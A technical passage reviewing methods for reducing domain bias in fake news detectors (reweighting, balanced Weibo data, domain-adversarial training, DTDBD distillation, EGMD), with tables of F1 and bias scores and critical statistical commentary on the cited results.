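Reweighting and logit correction can have different effects in a network flexible enough to fit every training item. Once the network's scores are close to the labels, the remaining errors are tiny, so reweighting changes little by multiplying them by 2.13. With logit correction, a real disaster item, which is one of the rare combinations, must still score 1.16 further towards "real" to reach the same loss as without the correction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that reweighting fails to provide this extra margin.

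The proof of the simple form assumes that each item belongs to only one group, but news domains overlap. A political story about COVID-19, for example, would need a correction that mixes the priors of both domains. The method beat earlier ones by an average of 5.5 points on image benchmarks where the program also had to infer the groups, but the paper includes no experiments on news.

*Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test on news. It studied detectors that compare a claim with ten retrieved snippets of evidence. A topic model grouped the claims, and the test claims came from topics absent from training. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over four detectors.

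| Remedy | PolitiFact, new topics | Snopes, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.622 |
| Less weight for items with telltale phrases (ReW) | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| Less weight for items that a biased model predicts (PoE) | 0.617 | 0.642 |
| Subtracting a biased model's output (CF) | 0.615 | 0.634 |
| Domain-adversarial training (EANN) | 0.610 | 0.644 |
| The team's own method (DAL) | 0.644 | 0.664 |

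The two reweighting methods and the subtraction method added 0.5 to 2 points on average. On Snopes, all three made two of the four detectors slightly worse. Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest that estimated weights are unstable and that subtraction can remove too much.

A method called DAL trains the detector so that it can't predict whether a claim is true from the claim alone or the evidence alone, and has to compare the two. A text-only detector trained this way would lose all the information it uses to classify, because it has no evidence to compare with the claim.

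None of these methods uses the domain–label weight described above, and F1 on new topics doesn't show whether errors became more even. But the results suggest that weakening suspicious associations improves performance on new topics only slightly, which fits the earlier estimate that the shares of fake news explain little of the performance loss there.

*Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain. Its method estimates how strongly each training item is tied to its domain or event and gives the strongly tied items less weight. After training on general Twitter news, it classified 75.4% of COVID-19 items from Weibo correctly, compared with 63.1% for the best other method. In the opposite direction it scored 69.3%, compared with 62.1%.

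Each test set has about 400 items, so the first gain is too large to be chance, but the second is less certain. The weights depend on how well the model predicts an item's label and the pattern of replies to it, not on the share of fake items in its domain, so the gain is not evidence about the domain's prior.

### Making the domains the same size

Feng and colleagues built Weibo_Balanced, a version of Weibo21 with more equal domain sizes, to test whether size differences cause domain bias. They added 5,314 items and removed 988, which cut the size ratio from 11.08 to 1.27. They then trained and tested five text-and-image detectors on each dataset.

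| Detector | Total, Weibo21 | Total, Weibo_Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| FSRU | 0.945 | 0.790 |
| MiMOE-FND | 0.906 | 0.793 |
| MMDFND | 1.586 | 1.151 |
| DAMMFND | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| EGMD | 0.542 | 0.338 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that imbalance is a major cause of domain bias, but that a detector needs the right design to benefit from balanced data. Their main evidence is that Total fell by 38% for their own detector, EGMD, but didn't change for DAMMFND.

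The experiment provides little evidence about the domain–label link, because the link barely weakened. The proportion of news that is fake still differs widely between domains, and knowing the domain still removes 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the label, compared with 0.068 before. In some domains, such as military news, the link changed direction instead of weakening.

In the normal example, the most accurate classifier has a true Total of 0.77 with the fake shares of Weibo_Balanced, slightly more than its 0.74 on Weibo21. This suggests that a detector that used the domain exactly as the data justify would show no improvement, much like DAMMFND.

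Chance can explain most of EGMD's improvement. Small domains have noisy error rates, and Weibo_Balanced has no very small domains. If the test sets are the same fraction of their datasets, a detector with 10% error rates in every domain would have a measured Total about 31% lower on Weibo_Balanced. EGMD also became slightly more accurate, which raises the expected fall to about 35%, compared with an actual fall of 38%.

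MMDFND provides better evidence that size matters. Its accuracy on science news rose from 75.0% to 91.1%. The first figure would match 21 correct answers out of 28, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57–87%. The second figure is above that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. More training data may well have helped.

The new items are a confound, though. They make up about 40% of Weibo_Balanced, and Feng and colleagues found them by searching for words common in the small domains. Items found this way may be more typical of their subject and easier to classify. In military news, at least 940 of the 1,057 real items are new, so the test set changed along with the training set.

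A simpler experiment, which needs no new items, would remove items with the more common label in each domain until half of the domain's items were fake. This would leave 6,866 of Weibo21's 9,128 items. One detector would be trained on this balanced set, and a control would be trained on the same number of items from each domain but with the original fake shares. Both would be tested on the same items. Any difference in their balance of false alarms and missed fakes would then come from the fake shares and the particular items removed. Repeating the removal at random would average out the effect of which items were removed.

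### Hiding the domain from the classifier

Domain-adversarial training attacks the detector's ability to recognise the domain. It involves three networks. An encoder turns the text into a vector, a label classifier uses the vector to decide whether the item is fake, and a domain classifier uses the same vector to guess the domain. The domain classifier learns to guess as well as it can, while the encoder and label classifier minimise

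label loss − λ × domain loss

Because of the minus sign, training pushes the encoder to produce vectors from which the domain classifier predicts the domain poorly. The number λ sets the weight of this goal relative to detecting fake news. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* as a zero-sum game between two players.

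If the encoder removed all domain information, its vectors would have the same distribution in every domain. The detector would then flag the same share of items in each, even though 76.2% of disaster items and 27.4% of finance items are fake. If it flagged half of each, it would get at least 26.2% of disaster items and 22.6% of finance items wrong. Flagging any other share would raise at least one of these minimum error rates.

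*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a classifier's verdicts are independent of the group, its error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For disaster and finance, that difference is 48.8 percentage points. Applying the same reasoning to all nine domains of Weibo21 gives a minimum overall error of 11.9%, even for a detector that could otherwise identify every fake. M3FEND, which uses the domain freely, misclassifies about 8% of items.

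The earlier theorem by Zhao and colleagues also covers encoders that hide the domain only partly. For disaster and finance, it gives a weaker minimum: when the domain is completely hidden, the two error rates must add up to at least about 9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on images of handwritten and printed digits from different collections. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten rounds of adversarial training, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the familiar one kept rising.

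Matching the distributions of two domains can also fail when both have the same share of fake items. Zhao and colleagues construct two domains with equal shares of each label, in which a simple rule classifies everything correctly. An encoder then makes the two distributions identical but matches each item with one of the opposite class in the other domain, so any rule that is right in one domain is wrong in the other. In news, an encoder could similarly match angry fake health stories with angry true reports about a labour dispute.

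Equal error rates don't require hiding the domain so completely. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier has equal error rates even when the groups have different base rates. An encoder could therefore hide the domain separately among the real items and among the fake ones. A perfect detector can do this by giving every real item one score and every fake item another. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the ordinary approach "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ, because better alignment then raises the minimum error.

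Makar and colleagues solve the same problem by combining the two remedies. They first reweight the data so that every group has the same label shares, then penalise differences between the groups' vectors. After reweighting, the penalty no longer conflicts with predicting the correct label, and it offsets some of the instability of reweighting. They show that the same penalty leads to inaccurate models without the weights.

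#### Adversarial training on fake news

Li and colleagues compared detectors with and without an adversarial part. EANN was originally designed to remove features of particular events, but in this comparison it used domain labels. The two "students" are simpler networks that take the output of a fixed BERT model as input.

| Detector and data | F1, without → with | Total, without → with |
|---|---|---|
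| EANN, Chinese | 0.913 → 0.902 | 0.966 → 0.785 |
| EANN, English | 0.806 → 0.802 | 0.469 → 0.267 |
| EDDFN, Chinese | 0.892 → 0.891 | 1.004 → 1.139 |
| EDDFN, English | 0.834 → 0.822 | 0.502 → 0.425 |
| TextCNN student, Chinese | 0.914 → 0.886 | 1.122 → 0.753 |
| BiGRU student, Chinese | 0.900 → 0.860 | 1.108 → 0.813 |

Overall F1 fell in all six comparisons, and Total fell in five. On a test set of a fifth of Weibo21, two equally uneven detectors can easily differ by 0.2 in Total by chance. The TextCNN student's fall of 0.37 is probably real, and the BiGRU student's fall of 0.30 may be. EANN's fall on the Chinese data and EDDFN's rise could both be due to chance. The English test set is larger and has fewer domains, so EANN's fall of 0.20 there is harder to attribute to chance. EANN's F1 on the English data was lower overall but slightly higher in each of the three domains, so it is unclear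 how much detection suffered there, if at all.

Li and colleagues attribute EDDFN's different result to its design, which keeps domain-specific features alongside the shared ones. Even if the adversary removes domain information from the shared features, the label classifier can still get it from the domain-specific ones. This explanation is plausible, but the rise is only 0.135, which may be too small to need explaining.

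The TextCNN student lost 2.8 points of F1, which amounts to about 50 more mistakes in a test set of 1,825 items. This is consistent with the theory, but the training didn't hide the domain completely. An F1 of 0.886 implies an error rate of a little over 11%, whereas a detector whose verdicts were independent of the domain would get at least 11.9% of items wrong even if it read the text perfectly.

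Adversarial training may not have lowered Total by hiding the domain. Li and colleagues plotted the students' internal vectors and report that the adversarially trained TextCNN student, in the version with the extra term described below, separated the domains more clearly than the ordinary one. Such plots can mislead, but hiding the domain should have made the separation less clear.

The printed training objective also adds the domain loss instead of subtracting it. Minimising this objective as written would train the encoder to make the domain easier to predict. Many programs reverse the sign in a separate step, so the formula may just be shorthand. Training a probe on the vectors from before and after adversarial training would show whether the domain had become harder to predict from them.

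### Learning from two teachers

Li and colleagues wanted to keep the lower Total without losing accuracy. Their method, DTDBD, uses knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of trained networks (the teachers). One teacher has more even error rates, and the other is more accurate.

1. **Train the "unbiased" teacher.** It has the same design as the student and learns by domain-adversarial training with an extra entropy term. A domain classifier that confidently mistakes every disaster item for a health item has a high loss, but its guesses still reveal the domain to anyone who knows the pattern. The entropy term rewards uncertainty instead, so the ideal guess spreads its probability over all nine domains.

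2. **Choose the "clean" teacher.** This is a domain-aware detector, either M3FEND or MDFEND, trained in the usual way. The program then fixes the weights of both teachers.

3. **Compare distances.** For each batch of news, the program calculates the squared distance between every pair of items in the unbiased teacher's internal vectors. It does the same for the student. A softmax turns both sets of distances into proportions, and the loss measures how much they differ. The student thus learns which items belong close together without having to copy the teacher's vectors or verdicts.

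4. **Compare verdicts.** A second loss measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the clean teacher's. If M3FEND gives a story a 70% chance of being fake, the student learns that the case is doubtful, which the bare label "fake" doesn't convey.

5. **Adjust the balance.** The student minimises a weighted sum of these two losses and the ordinary label loss. From the second round of training, the program changes the teachers' weights according to how the student's F1 and bias have changed:

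new weight of unbiased teacher = m × old weight − (1 − m) × (ΔBias − ΔF1)

The clean teacher gets 1 minus this weight. The number m, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the balance shifts. The rule makes sense if ΔBias is the *reduction* in bias, so that the unbiased teacher's weight rises when bias gets worse. With m = 0.9 and no change in either measure, the unbiased teacher's weight shrinks by a tenth each round, so the student gradually learns more from the clean teacher, which is more accurate.

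Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on Weibo21, with M3FEND as the clean teacher.

| Training | TextCNN student, F1 | Total | BiGRU student, F1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.914 | 1.122 | 0.900 | 1.108 |
| Adversarial | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.860 | 0.813 |
| Adversarial with entropy term (the unbiased teacher) | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.874 | 0.796 |
| Verdicts of the clean teacher only | 0.919 | 1.099 | 0.913 | 0.969 |
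| Distances of the unbiased teacher only | 0.911 | 0.779 | 0.898 | 0.869 |
| Both teachers, fixed balance | 0.921 | 0.951 | 0.913 | 0.861 |
| Both teachers, changing balance (full DTDBD) | 0.929 | 0.748 | 0.914 | 0.763 |

Nearly all of the reduction in Total comes from the unbiased teacher's distances. Used alone, they lower the TextCNN student's Total by 0.34 and its F1 by only 0.3 points. Imitating the clean teacher's predictions mainly raises F1. The entropy term recovers more than a point of F1 in both students, but its effect on Total is too small to distinguish from chance. The changing balance lowers Total by 0.20 in one student and 0.10 in the other, and these reductions are also too small to distinguish from chance.

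The full method's TextCNN student has a higher F1 than M3FEND (0.929 compared with 0.921) and a lower Total (0.748 compared with 1.097). The F1 difference is about 15 of 1,825 items. The fall in Total is larger than chance would usually produce, but a few items can account for much of it. The test set has about 19 fake science stories, so detecting three more of them could lower the science false negative rate by 16 points. The false negative part of Total fell by 24 points overall, and the student's F1 improved most on science, from 0.820 to 0.926.

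On a test set of this size, a detector with equal error rates would have an average Total of about 0.5. The best classifier in the normal example, which uses the priors in full, would average about 0.92. DTDBD's Total of 0.748 is roughly midway between the two, so it could still reflect some real unevenness in error rates.

The English results are less favourable:

| Detector | F1 | Total | F1, GossipCop | F1, PolitiFact | F1, COVID |
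|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 0.811 | 0.279 | 0.795 | 0.715 | 0.885 |
| StyleLSTM | 0.827 | 0.280 | 0.798 | 0.812 | 0.926 |
| M3FEND | 0.845 | 0.587 | 0.824 | 0.848 | 0.939 |
| DTDBD, taught by MDFEND | 0.829 | 0.261 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.926 |
| DTDBD, taught by M3FEND | 0.836 | 0.270 | 0.807 | 0.829 | 0.933 |

DTDBD more than halves M3FEND's Total, a difference too large to be due to chance. But its F1 is lower than M3FEND's in every domain, so by that measure the errors became more even without detection improving in any domain. Its Total is only slightly lower than a plain TextCNN's, and that difference could be due to chance. StyleLSTM, which has no debiasing, is within a point of both DTDBD versions in overall F1 and has almost the same Total. On this dataset, the method seems mostly to undo unevenness that the domain-aware design introduced.

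Li and colleagues suggest that the English result is weaker because the three domains have little in common, so the student has few shared features to learn. Differences in the proportion of fake news don't explain the result any better, since GossipCop and COVID have almost the same proportion.

It is hard to tell from DTDBD what causes domain bias, because the method changes the student's internal geometry, its training targets and the balance between them, but leaves the fake share of every domain unchanged. The plots show domains more mixed in the full method than in the unbiased teacher, yet the teacher has the lower Total, so less visible domain information doesn't always come with more even errors. Training the same student on reweighted items would have tested the role of the fake shares far more directly, without any teachers.

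### Keeping the domain and restraining its use

EGMD, the detector by Feng and colleagues, uses the domain instead of trying to hide it. It takes in text and an image, measures how well they match, and combines them into one vector. A teacher network then rescales the vector with domain-specific settings and passes it to several expert networks. The student network consists of the domain-specific branches described earlier.

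Two features of the training could limit the influence of domain priors. The first is that the training loss penalises disagreement between branches, as would occur if a disaster branch added 1.16 to every score and a finance branch subtracted 0.97. The second is the running average of each domain's vectors, which Feng and colleagues also use as an anchor to stop the branches from drifting apart.

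The rescaling step subtracts the average vector of the training batch, divides by the spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift for each domain. Feng and colleagues say this aligns the domains, but if a batch mixes several domains, subtracting the same average from every item leaves the differences between domains intact. Only the learned scale and shift could remove those differences, and they could equally well store each domain's prior.

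Removing the rescaling nevertheless raised Total from 0.55 to 0.94 on the older Weibo dataset and from 0.54 to 0.65 on Weibo21. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points both times. The first rise is probably not due to chance, but the second may be. Adding the detector's parts one at a time on Weibo21 gave Totals of 0.93, 0.77, 0.70, 0.59 and 0.54. No single drop is larger than chance usually produces, but Total fell at every step.

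EGMD had the lowest Total in the study on every dataset. It scored 0.55 on the older Weibo data, where the next best detector scored 0.81, and 0.36 on the English FineFake data, where the next best scored 0.50. This consistency is better evidence than any one comparison, because the datasets contain different news.

The size of EGMD's lead on Weibo21 is less certain. Its published accuracies fit a test set of about a tenth of the data, including 28 science items. With so few items, chance alone would give a detector with equal error rates a Total of about 0.7, so EGMD's 0.54 shows no measurable unevenness. But DAMMFND's accuracy of 94.12% on science is impossible with 28 items, even as an average over five runs, though it would fit 16 correct out of 17. Feng and colleagues state that all the detectors used the same split, but DAMMFND seems to have been tested on different items. If so, the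 difference in items could explain part of the gap between its Total of 0.93 and EGMD's 0.54.
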